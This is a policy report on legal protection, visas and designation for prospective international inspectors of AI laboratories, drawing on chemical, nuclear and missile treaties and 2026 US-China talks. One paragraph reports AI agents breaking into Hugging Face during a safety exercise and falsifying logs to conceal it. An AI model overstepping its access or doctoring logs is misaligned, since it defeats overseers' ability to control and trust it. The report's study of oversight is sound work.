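# Safe passage and legal protection for international AI inspectors

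## What AI inspectors would do and what could happen to them

International AI inspectors would enter AI laboratories and data centers in another state, under the authority of a treaty or an international body, to check that the work there stays within agreed limits. No such inspectors exist today, since no treaty gives anyone a right of entry to another country's AI facilities. Other fields have long had international inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about a hundred inspection staff, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities.

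The *host state* is the state on whose territory an inspection takes place. The *sending side* is the state or international body that appoints the inspectors. *Safe passage* is permission and protection to enter, cross and leave a territory unharmed. The host state may not be the home country of the company under inspection. Chinese firms can rent computing power in data centers abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to restrict the chips in those centers too, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement that covered rented machines would send inspectors into third countries, which may have had no part in negotiating it.

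### What there is to check

A *training run* is the computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to input. Companies train models on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. They install thousands of these chips in data centers, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. The first stage of training, pre-training, builds general ability from huge quantities of text and other data. Post-training then improves the model at particular tasks, such as writing code. Inference is the running of the finished model, and includes the work of *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

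All these activities can happen on the same chips, which makes AI harder to inspect than a poison. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector who counts the chips learns how much computing a site could do but very little about what it is doing. Finding that out requires looking at the queued jobs, the training data and the code, and probably asking the staff questions.

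Some inspection work requires no site visit. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes how two governments could look for secret projects. They could make the few leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, compare the total with the computing power at declared sites, and also check satellite images and electricity consumption. This would reveal missing chips and undeclared buildings, but not whether a known building was running a forbidden computing job.

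Engineers hope to close that gap with devices that report on a chip's workload without exposing the owner's secrets. But the inspected government has physical control of the chips. Sceptics, as summarised by AI Frontiers, argue that a determined state could fake workloads, extract cryptographic keys from the hardware or even flip bits with a laser, and that a defence against all this may take years of research. The commentary does not dispute these technical objections and proposes sending human inspectors in the meantime.

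Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also say that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They distinguish verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, and regard the three as complementary. The case for human inspectors therefore rests partly on the current limits of the technology, and it could weaken if the devices improve.

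Inspectors would rely heavily on company logs, which can be falsified. When nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that controlled the building could presumably falsify logs more carefully. This is a reason to have someone on site who can compare the records with the machines and the people there, though they might still miss a good forgery.

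### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that provides for resident inspectors, who would be stationed on site and approve training runs. This would give them more power than observing alone. An inspector who withholds approval leaves very expensive chips idle and delays a product, so the company, and perhaps its government, would have a direct interest in changing the inspector's mind.

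AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would let inspectors see more but give them less power. American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have wide physical access to offices and data centers, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code repositories and data on chip use. The commentary compares this access to that of a company's chief information security officer, but without the power to operate anything. It argues that much of what inspectors would need already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could direct AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones they trust, to search the records and flag possible violations for a human to review.

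Inspectors would use this access to enforce specific rules. To stop AI systems from designing their own successors without human control, inspectors could audit whether the jobs that use the most computing power are research into new capabilities. They could also limit how long agents work unattended, monitor how much computing power a company uses to run models internally, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs on their own. They could measure how much post-training improved a model and inspect which abilities the training data targeted. A government could then allow post-training for medicine or resistance to misuse while blocking a general jump in ability. Inspectors could also check that a data center was suitable only for inference, or that its emergency shutdown worked.

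AI Frontiers claims that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide under such scrutiny, but rival states have never tried inspections like this. The commentary compares them to US and Russian inspectors counting warheads by hand at each other's bases, but warheads stay the same from one visit to the next. Counting warheads also teaches an inspector little about how to build one, while a competent engineer would learn a great deal from reading a laboratory's internal messages for a year.

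In the third proposal, Andersson Sundén and colleagues call for a new international inspectorate. It would be modelled on the OPCW, particularly in how it involves industry, and would borrow its technical design from the body that monitors for nuclear tests. It would monitor mostly remotely, through a network collecting data on power grids, semiconductor exports and cloud computing, along with any telemetry companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would also make routine visits to the largest facilities.

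The three authors also propose a right of *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of a violation, and would let unusual computing activity trigger it automatically. They reason that formal challenges tend to go unused when the suspected violator is backed by a great power, because no state is willing to make the accusation. An automatic trigger would spare governments from having to make it, but would not reduce any hostility the inspectors faced on arrival.

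The same authors concede that staffing is a weakness. They put pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. They also say that the OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits service to seven years. Rival laboratories would like to hire anyone qualified to inspect an AI laboratory, so a host company will wonder whether its inspector plans to work for a competitor next.

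### Who sends the inspectors

Negotiators of older treaties had to choose between sending their own people and trusting an institution. The Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University shows how they chose. It holds 99 verified compliance mechanisms, the separate arrangements for checking that parties keep their word, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sort the inspectors into three models. In the most common, which they call party-on-party, states inspect each other. In the second, the agreement creates a new organisation to do the inspections, and in the third, the parties use inspectors from an existing organisation.

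Under two-party agreements, states almost always inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports this arrangement in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. Among multilateral mechanisms, 53% have states inspect each other, 26% use bodies created by the treaty, and 21% use outside bodies. Chennery and colleagues say the mechanisms come from 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues say 33. Neither group explains the difference, but it doesn't affect the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms.

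Institutions run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. This is plausible, because an accusation from a rival is easier to dismiss as politics than a finding from a neutral secretariat.

These counts cover only what treaties provide for, so they don't show how often anyone used the provisions or whether the inspectors came home safely. The bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name are also all between Washington and Moscow, including the 1987 missile treaty that put thirty American inspectors beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. The apparent pattern in two-party agreements may therefore largely reflect the habits of these two states.

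The two groups draw different advice from the same database. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments and prepare an international body for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will be insufficient once AI development is global. The choice matters a good deal for inspectors' safety. An inspector sent by a rival government has that government's backing, and *reciprocity*, in which each side treats the other's inspectors as its own are treated, gives the host a reason for restraint. But the host also sees that inspector as an agent of its main competitor. An official of an international body attracts less suspicion but lacks military backing.

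### What could happen to an inspector

In most inspection systems, the sending side proposes named inspectors and the host accepts or refuses them, a procedure called *designation*. A host that wants no inspection can obstruct it before the inspectors travel by rejecting the best-qualified candidates or delaying their visas. In a challenge inspection, a delay of a few days may be enough to hide a violation, because a company can stop a computing job and clean up its records faster than a state can move a missile.

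The most serious legal danger is arrest as a spy. Whole-lab inspection would have a foreign national reading a strategic company's messages and code every day, and without a treaty many states would call that espionage. AI Frontiers responds to the worry about secrets by arguing that they leak anyway, because staff move between companies, computer networks are penetrable, and states can bribe or coerce insiders, especially Chinese nationals at American laboratories. This argument has some force about how much a company would lose, but it doesn't help the inspector. A security service that already expects foreigners to steal from the laboratory will first suspect the foreigner with access to everything, and the commentary proposes no legal protection for the people who would have that access.

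International law offers inspectors protections that vary in scope. *Privileges and immunities* are exemptions from the host state's laws and courts that let inspectors do their job. *Functional immunity* is narrower and covers only acts performed as part of an inspector's official duties. If an inspector with functional immunity copies a file, whether the police may act depends on whether copying it was part of the job. The sending side can lift an inspector's immunity in a given case, which is called a *waiver*.

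The host government may be more interested in an inspector's papers than in the inspector. Notes, copied logs and laptops hold the evidence of a violation, but they are also likely to contain trade secrets, which gives the government a respectable reason to seize them at the airport. *Inviolability* bars the host state from arresting a person, or from searching or seizing protected premises, papers or equipment. Inspection treaties usually pair it with *managed access*, rules that let inspectors check a site while the host shields unrelated secrets. Hackers can also steal the same material remotely. An inspector's computer would contain details of a leading laboratory's work and weak points, which would interest other governments as well as the host.

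A company that loses months because an inspector refused a training run, or that finds its methods in a competitor's product, could sue the inspector personally. The cost of a defence might deter inspectors even if the claim failed. Intimidation leaves less of a record than a lawsuit. Someone might follow an inspector home, or a stranger might mention their children's school. Inspectors who stay for months are more exposed to intimidation than those who fly in for a week.

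Inspectors might also be physically attacked by a crowd or a single angry employee. A worse possibility follows from the AI Frontiers commentary, which argues that if either country refused or revoked access, the other could still slow it down by sabotaging chip suppliers and launching cyberattacks on training runs. Inspectors caught in the host state when an agreement collapsed would then be living beside their own government's targets. The host might suspect them of helping to choose those targets and of causing any unexplained failure in the data center.

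A host that mistreats inspectors will seldom admit to breaking the agreement. It may claim that the sending side broke it first and that its own act is a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take, within legal limits, in response to another state's breach. How tempted a host is to claim this may depend on the *capability gap*, the difference between the AI systems two parties can build and use, because the more advanced side has more to hide and the other has more to learn.

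Help could also be slow to come for an inspector held by Chinese police, who would have to wait for China's top leadership to respond. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who has questioned how useful the existing US–China military hotline is. Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023, and Freeman expects any Chinese response in a crisis to wait for the top leadership, possibly for days.

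### Where things stood in late 2026

Governments were not close to doing any of this. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts. The Straits Times reported that the proposals consist of red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks, a common definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. They do not include an inspectorate, and neither government publicly endorsed them.

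Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Both official statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised a further exchange by or in November. Expectations for it were low. Experts who spoke to VOA in October thought the two countries could set up a system for notifying incidents but not comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, noted that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

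On 11 November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue, to be held in Shenzhen, would include sharing testing methods and setting up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human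 control.

Trump went a little further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. Neither KJZZ nor VOA reported a separate session of the dialogue, and none of these accounts mentions a right for either country to enter the other's laboratories. The guardrails could in principle come to include such a right, but Trump's other remarks that week suggest they would not involve an international inspectorate. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

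The closest thing to inspectors that anyone had promised was outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Both pledges are voluntary and do not require any government to admit anyone. An evaluator working at a company under these pledges has no immunity from arrest and no right to enter a laboratory in another country.

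## Designation, visas and travel to the site

Designation gives the host state its chance to refuse an inspector. Many of the later rules on visas, airports and escorts are meant to stop the host from reopening that decision at the border.

### Getting onto the list

The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, under agreements with individual states that follow a model text called INFCIRC/153. Under this model, the agency's Director General sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each official he proposes as an inspector, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. He can't designate anyone without the state's consent, so a state can seemingly block a candidate by not replying. The state can also object at any time after designation, and the model doesn't require it to give a reason. The agency must then propose someone else.

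If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The model does not specify how many refusals count as repeated or what the Board should do about them. The Board's one strong measure is to find that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, and report the state under the IAEA's statute. It seems very unlikely to do that over two or three rejected officials.

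Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, the protocol includes a simpler procedure for designating inspectors.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a state that doesn't object to a proposed inspector is treated as having accepted them. Part II of the convention's Verification Annex, *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and experience. Each state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to object in writing. Anyone it hasn't objected to by then counts as designated. Because the 30 days run from the acknowledgement, a state that is slow to acknowledge the list gains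 time.

A CWC member has a wide right to refuse inspectors and can also object to one later, but a later objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone named on that team. It must also accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation. If its refusals hamper the work, the OPCW's Director-General must refer the problem to the Executive Council, the organisation's governing committee of member states.

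Challenge inspections have stricter staffing rules, according to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The Director-General picks the team from a separate list of specially designated inspectors. No team member may be a national of the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state can propose an observer to accompany the team.

### From the visa to the gate

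An accepted inspector still needs a visa. Under the IAEA model, the state should grant one "as quickly as possible", with no deadline. The Additional Protocol is firmer. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American nonprofit, the process takes up to one month and leads to a multiple-entry visa valid for at least a year. CWC members have 30 days after acknowledging the list of inspectors to issue multiple-entry visas, which must last at least two years. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* would require a state to issue the visa within 48 hours of an application or when the team arrives.

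The CWC method is safer than the 48-hour method for a surprise inspection. The inspector already holds the visa before anyone has chosen a site, so the application reveals nothing about the inspection and an embassy can't stall it. A visa on arrival also avoids the embassy, but it leaves the decision to an official at the airport.

The notice a host receives before an inspection varies. Under the IAEA model, the host gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to the plants that handle the most sensitive material, and a week's notice of most others. The notice includes the inspectors' names and, if they are coming from abroad, their time and place of arrival. The agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice. Under the Additional Protocol, the minimum is 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration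 (NNSA, 2020).

Each CWC member also names its points of entry in advance, and inspectors must be able to reach any site in the country from at least one of them within 12 hours. Changes to these points take 30 days to take effect, so a host can't withdraw one while inspectors are on their way. The test-ban protocol would allow 24 hours to get from a point of entry to the site.

If commercial flights are too slow or too few for a challenge inspection, the Secretariat can use its own or a chartered aircraft. Every CWC member gives the Secretariat a standing diplomatic clearance number for such flights, so it doesn't have to apply for permission each time. The Secretariat sends the flight plan at least six hours before the aircraft leaves its last foreign airfield. The host must approve the plan at least three hours before departure, and then provide parking, fuel and a guard for the aircraft.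 These details matter because a government can use them to obstruct an inspection without openly refusing it. Visas and flights were also the main issues in a dispute between the United States and Russia over New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty.

At the airport the host may check the team's equipment against a list that the member states have approved, and may exclude anything without the Secretariat's authenticating documents and devices. The check must not delay the team. Chemical inspectors might bring a sampling kit, but an AI inspector would probably bring a computer with software for reading logs. A host would have much more reason to worry about what that software could do once connected to a laboratory's network. Examining it properly could take weeks, so this would have to be done before an inspection is called.

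The host must then let the team in immediately and do "everything in its power" to ensure the team's safe conduct to the site, with an escort or by other means. Under the general rules, the team should reach the site within 12 hours of landing, and the staff there have up to three hours to brief it. Host officials may accompany the inspectors throughout, as under the IAEA model, provided they don't delay the inspectors.

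Challenge inspections allow much more delay, mainly because the two sides may disagree about where the site ends. The host can reject the perimeter that the accusing state drew and propose a larger one. It has up to 36 hours after the team lands to bring it to the perimeter, where the two sides can negotiate for another 72 hours. A timetable in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, shows that the inspection itself may start as late as 108 hours after arrival. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the host may have five days' warning before inspectors enter the site.

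CWC members issue transit visas as well as entry visas and must facilitate the passage of inspectors travelling to another state's site. The inspectors have some immunity while in transit. If a member state has a facility on another member's territory, both states take part in designating the inspectors and receive notice at the same time. If the territory belongs to a state outside the convention, the member with the facility must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in. If it fails, it must show that it took those measures.

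This last rule would be a weak basis for inspecting rented AI chips. A company that rents computing power in a third country doesn't own the building, and its government could truthfully say that the decision belonged to someone else. For rented machines, the country hosting the data center would have to join the agreement and accept the inspectors itself.

Inspectors' departure receives less attention than their arrival. The CWC requires the host to do everything in its power to ensure safe conduct both to the site and to a point of exit. The visas also cover exit, so a state that requires permission to leave has granted it in advance. But the host does not have to guarantee safe conduct. It could say that roads were closed or that it had to ground all flights, and the inspectors would have no independent means of leaving.

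### Iran's objection to experienced inspectors

On 16 September 2023 Iran informed the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designation of several inspectors, having recently withdrawn another's. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023), the Director General, described them as among the agency's most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment, the process used to make reactor fuel and, taken further, material for bombs. He said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country, a group that did not include every inspector who could work there.

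Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion of IAEA inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The inspectors worked for an international agency, but their neutral status did not protect them from losing access over a dispute between states.

Iran's safeguards agreement with the agency, in force since 1974, allows it to object to inspectors, and Grossi acknowledged that the measure was "formally permitted". But he condemned Iran's use of this right as disproportionate and unprecedented, and asked the government to reconsider. Three days later the four governments that Iran had blamed supported him in their *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), published on the German Federal Foreign Office's website. In November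 Grossi still called the exclusion a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, as quoted in Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Board met that month and took no action against Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

The effect on inspections is harder to measure. Grossi said that the withdrawals directly and severely affected the agency's ability to inspect effectively, but his statement doesn't identify any visit that failed to take place. As head of the agency, he also had an interest in stressing the harm. The most likely loss was in quality, because a less experienced inspector can check a seal or read a meter but may not notice a set of centrifuges connected in an unusual way. Iran was also denying visas to agency officials, according to a complaint that a group of states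 made to the Board in a *Joint Statement* published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Under the chemical convention's rules, Iran could still have excluded the experts, but its objections would have taken effect only after 30 days. In that time the agency could have sent the experts on one more visit, and Iran could not have removed anyone from the team once it had received notice of the inspection.

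### Reaching a data center in 24 hours

MIRI's draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), models its challenge inspections on the CWC's but sets a much shorter deadline. Any party can request an inspection of a suspected site on the basis of credible information. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus. The state where the site is located must then grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. Both the inspected and the requesting party must approve the team, and a technical body created by the agreement works with the parties to keep lists of approved inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory, unless the Council changes the limit.

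The consensus rule could defeat this procedure before it starts. If the United States suspected a site in China, it would need China's agreement before the 24 hours began. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Another version of the draft, *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority and has the agreement's own agency conduct the inspection. A majority rule would help only on a council with more than two members. The limit of 20 inspections protects the host from harassment, and under the consensus rule either of the two founding powers could block an increase.

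The table below compares two teams in a case where the Council does agree, counting the hours from its call. The first team flies ten hours from abroad, and each step after the call takes as long as the CWC's general rules allow. The second already lives in the host country and needs two hours to assemble and eight to travel. The flight and travel times are assumptions.

| Step | Team from abroad | Team already in the country |
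|---|---|---|
| Council calls the inspection and the host receives the names and any flight plan | 0 | 0 |
| Team departs | 6 | 2 |
| Team lands at the point of entry | 16 | not needed |
| Team reaches the gate | 28 | 10 |
| Briefing ends and inspectors go in | 31 | 13 |

The team from abroad misses the deadline by seven hours even though nobody obstructs it. If the host used the 36 hours that the CWC allows for transport in a challenge inspection, the team would reach the gate at hour 52. Cutting the flight notice from six hours to two would put the team on the ground at hour 12, with 12 hours left for the equipment check, the drive and the briefing. The team could finish these in time, but a storm or a customs dispute could use up the margin. The team already in the country has 11 hours to spare. Resident inspectors at declared data centers, whom the draft also provides for, could form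 such a team if the host had approved them for challenge inspections as well.

Neither schedule leaves time to choose people or issue documents. Before the call, the host must have approved the names, issued the visas, given the aircraft its clearance number and examined the equipment. The host also needs an escort on standby and an official with the authority to order a company to admit the inspectors. The two sides need a rule that settles the perimeter if they disagree, because negotiating it by the CWC's method would take three times as long as the whole deadline.

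Private ownership also complicates access. Under US regulations for chemical challenge inspections, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives written notice to the owner and the operator of the premises, or posts a notice at the site if it can't deliver one. For IAEA visits under the Additional Protocol, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* require the team to show its credentials to the owner or operator before entering, and allow for a warrant that sets the scope of the visit. A judge who received a warrant application for an AI laboratory at hour 3 might reasonably want more than a day to read it, so the law would have to settle in advance what evidence is enough and which court is on call.

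The article on challenge inspections in the MIRI draft sets no rules for inspectors' visas, aircraft or points of entry. It promises safe-conduct travel documents and secure transit to whistleblowers, but not to inspectors. These omissions are understandable because the draft leaves much detail for later annexes. However, a host could comply with the article as written and keep the site open for the full 24 hours while the inspectors were still waiting at an embassy for their visas.

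Some evidence may be gone even if the team arrives on time. The draft allows officials from a party to watch the site during the 24 hours and to inspect people and vehicles as they leave. This is stricter than the CWC, which exempts departing staff and their personal cars from inspection, but it suits AI better because a storage drive fits in a pocket. Officials at the gate can't see files being deleted or copied over a network, so preserving that evidence would require ordering the company to keep its logs and data intact from the moment of the call.

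A requesting state can also reveal its suspicions before the inspection deadlines start to run. The draft has a separate procedure for raising concerns, which gives the accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. A government that started with this procedure, as diplomats usually would, might give the other side most of a week to hide evidence. It can go straight to the Council instead, although the accused party may be a member.

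### What the host's veto is worth

Despite the Iranian case, hosts should have some say over who is on the inspection team, because they can have good reasons to refuse someone. Intelligence services have a strong incentive to try to place someone on a team with access to a leading laboratory. The host may know things about a candidate that the sending side doesn't know or won't admit. It may also fairly object to a candidate's ties to a rival company. A government that couldn't refuse anyone would probably either stay out of the agreement or treat every inspector as a spy after arrival, which would be worse for the inspectors.

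A host can refuse an inspector without giving a reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it is honest and suspects a spy, or is cheating and wants to keep out a capable inspector. A simple count of inspectors also understates how much expertise matters in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, and they cite a common belief that only some hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Few of these people would take an inspector's salary. If an AI inspectorate lost a third of its best specialists, as the IAEA did in Iran, it might have nobody to replace them.

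Because both sides must approve the inspectors, the accusing state can reject anyone it thinks too soft on the host, which makes a clean result more believable. But each side will tend to reject the people it most fears, which may leave only inspectors who worry neither side. The draft is also unclear about whether a party approves individuals once, when they join the list, or approves each team after the Council's call. If it approves each team, the host could keep rejecting teams until the 24 hours ran out.

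Copying the CWC's ban on nationals of the accusing and accused states would make the shortage worse. The ban is sensible for chemistry, because many countries have good chemists, but in a challenge between the United States and China it would exclude citizens of the two countries where most of the leading AI developers are. The MIRI draft has no such ban and relies on mutual approval. That seems the better choice, because an American engineer whom China has accepted would be more useful in a Chinese laboratory than an inspector from a neutral country who can't understand the code.

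The CWC's other limits on the veto would suit AI inspections. A host could still refuse inspectors, but it would have to do so before it knew which site was under suspicion, and its refusals would not affect a team already on its way. The requirement to accept enough inspectors needs changing because it specifies only their number, not their skill. A host could satisfy it by accepting many generalists while refusing everyone who understood training runs. The Director-General's duty to report refusals that hamper the work would cover such a case, but the IAEA's Board had a similar complaint before it in November 2023 and did nothing.

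## Immunity from arrest and prosecution

A visa lets an inspector enter a country but does not protect them from its police and courts. That protection requires immunity, which varies widely between treaties. A host country that suspects a diplomat of spying can do little more than expel them, but it may detain an ordinary UN employee while lawyers dispute whether the act was part of the employee's job.

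### Diplomatic immunity

Diplomats have the broadest protection. The *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 1961), a treaty that nearly every state has joined, bars the host from arresting or detaining a diplomat for any reason. The host's criminal courts have no power over diplomats, even for acts unrelated to their work, such as drunk driving. Its civil courts can hear a case against a diplomat only if it concerns private real estate, an inheritance, or professional or commercial activity outside official duties.

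This protection starts when the diplomat enters the country to take up the post. It lasts until the diplomat leaves or has had a reasonable time to do so, and after that covers only official acts. Third countries must also respect this protection while a diplomat travels to or from a post, provided those countries have issued any visa they require. A diplomat who is a citizen or permanent resident of the host country has immunity only for official acts, and the host must consent before one of its own citizens can be appointed.

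The host's main remedy is expulsion. It can declare a diplomat *persona non grata* (an unwelcome person) at any time and without giving a reason. The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end their duties, and if it takes too long, the host can stop recognising the person as a diplomat. The sending state can also waive immunity, but it must do so expressly. In 1997 Georgia waived immunity for a diplomat who had killed a sixteen-year-old girl while driving drunk in Washington, and an American court sent him to prison.

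Governments could use existing law to protect AI inspectors from arrest by making them members of an embassy, but that status alone would not give them access to a private laboratory. The Vienna Convention gives diplomats no right to enter one. It also allows the host to close areas to them for reasons of national security, and they may gather information only by "lawful means".

### Immunity for official acts

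International organisations usually get functional immunity for their staff, modelled on the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, adopted by the United Nations (1946). UN officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Only the most senior officials have diplomatic immunity. The convention does not separately ban the arrest of other officials, so police can arrest a UN employee they suspect of theft, which is not an official act.

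The convention gives *experts on mission*, who carry out a task for the UN without being on its staff, more protection from arrest than permanent employees. The host may not arrest or detain them during the mission, including their journeys. Their immunity from legal process for what they say and do as part of the mission continues after it ends.

The IAEA's 1959 agreement on privileges and immunities gives inspectors the immunity of officials. While they are inspecting or travelling to and from an inspection, they also have the protections of experts, as far as their work requires. A host that no longer wants an IAEA inspector can withdraw its acceptance of that inspector, as Iran did in 2023.

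Under the UN convention, the Secretary-General can waive the immunity of officials and experts, and must do so if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. The convention has no procedure for expelling them. It also makes no exception for those who are citizens of the host state, though some governments added one when they joined. Mexico's reservation, reproduced on vLex, lets Mexican UN officials keep their immunity for official acts but not their exemption from tax or national service.

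A new organisation doesn't acquire these protections automatically. Katzenberg and Kuthiala (2026), in *Innovations in Multilateralism*, write that for most of its history INTERPOL, the international police organisation, had consistent protection only in the country of its headquarters. Elsewhere its officials relied on ad hoc assurances or goodwill. INTERPOL presented a general agreement on these protections to its members in November 2025 and opened it for signature. An AI inspectorate with only a headquarters agreement would have the same problem in every other country it inspected.

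Katzenberg and Kuthiala, who both work for INTERPOL, say the new agreement also makes clear that immunity covers administrative as well as judicial proceedings, because the older phrase "every form of legal process" had caused confusion. This would matter to AI inspectors, since a data protection or export control agency can impose a fine without going to court.

### What inspection treaties add

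The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors a diplomat's protection from arrest and immunity from criminal and civil courts. These protections apply from arrival to departure, and afterwards for official acts. Other member states must give inspectors a diplomat's protection in transit. The annex makes no exception for citizens of the host state. The accusing state's observer at a challenge inspection has the same personal immunity as the inspectors.

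In return, inspectors must respect local law and keep strictly to their mandate. If the host thinks an inspector has abused immunity, it can consult the OPCW's Director-General to establish whether this happened and prevent a repetition. The Director-General may waive immunity but is not required to. The annex gives the host no power to expel an inspector on the spot. The test-ban treaty's protocol repeats the clauses on abuse and waiver.

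The United States and the Soviet Union used similar immunities in two missile treaties. The 1987 INF treaty eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles by June 1991, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The 1991 START treaty limited long-range nuclear weapons. Both treaties gave inspectors the same protection from arrest and immunity from courts as diplomats throughout their stay. Both also required inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting side, so the problem of immunity for host nationals never arose. Only the inspecting government could waive an inspector's immunity.

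The missile treaties made it much easier to remove inspectors than the chemical convention does. Under the INF inspection protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, the host could determine, without having to prove it to anyone, that an inspector had broken the inspection rules or had ever committed a crime on its territory. The other side then had to take the inspector off the list and out of the country immediately.

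The START rules, in the US Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, were initially narrower, letting the host reject a proposed inspector only if that person was under indictment on its territory, had a conviction, or had previously been expelled by the host. The host could reject monitors who would live beside a missile factory simply because it found them unacceptable. Negotiators of an AI agreement might want the same distinction between visiting and resident inspectors. The indictment rule would be risky, though, because a government that controls its prosecutors can produce an indictment whenever it needs one.

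| | Diplomats | UN officials | UN experts on mission | CWC inspectors | INF and START inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Forbidden | No separate ban | Forbidden during mission | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Criminal charges | Immune for all acts | Immune for official acts | Immune for mission acts | Immune for all acts | Immune for all acts |
| Civil suits | Immune, with three exceptions | Immune for official acts | Immune for mission acts | As for diplomats | As for diplomats |
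| Duration | From entry until departure or a reasonable time to leave | No fixed period | Mission and its journeys | Arrival to departure | Whole stay |
| After departure | Official acts | No express rule | Mission acts | Official acts | Official acts |
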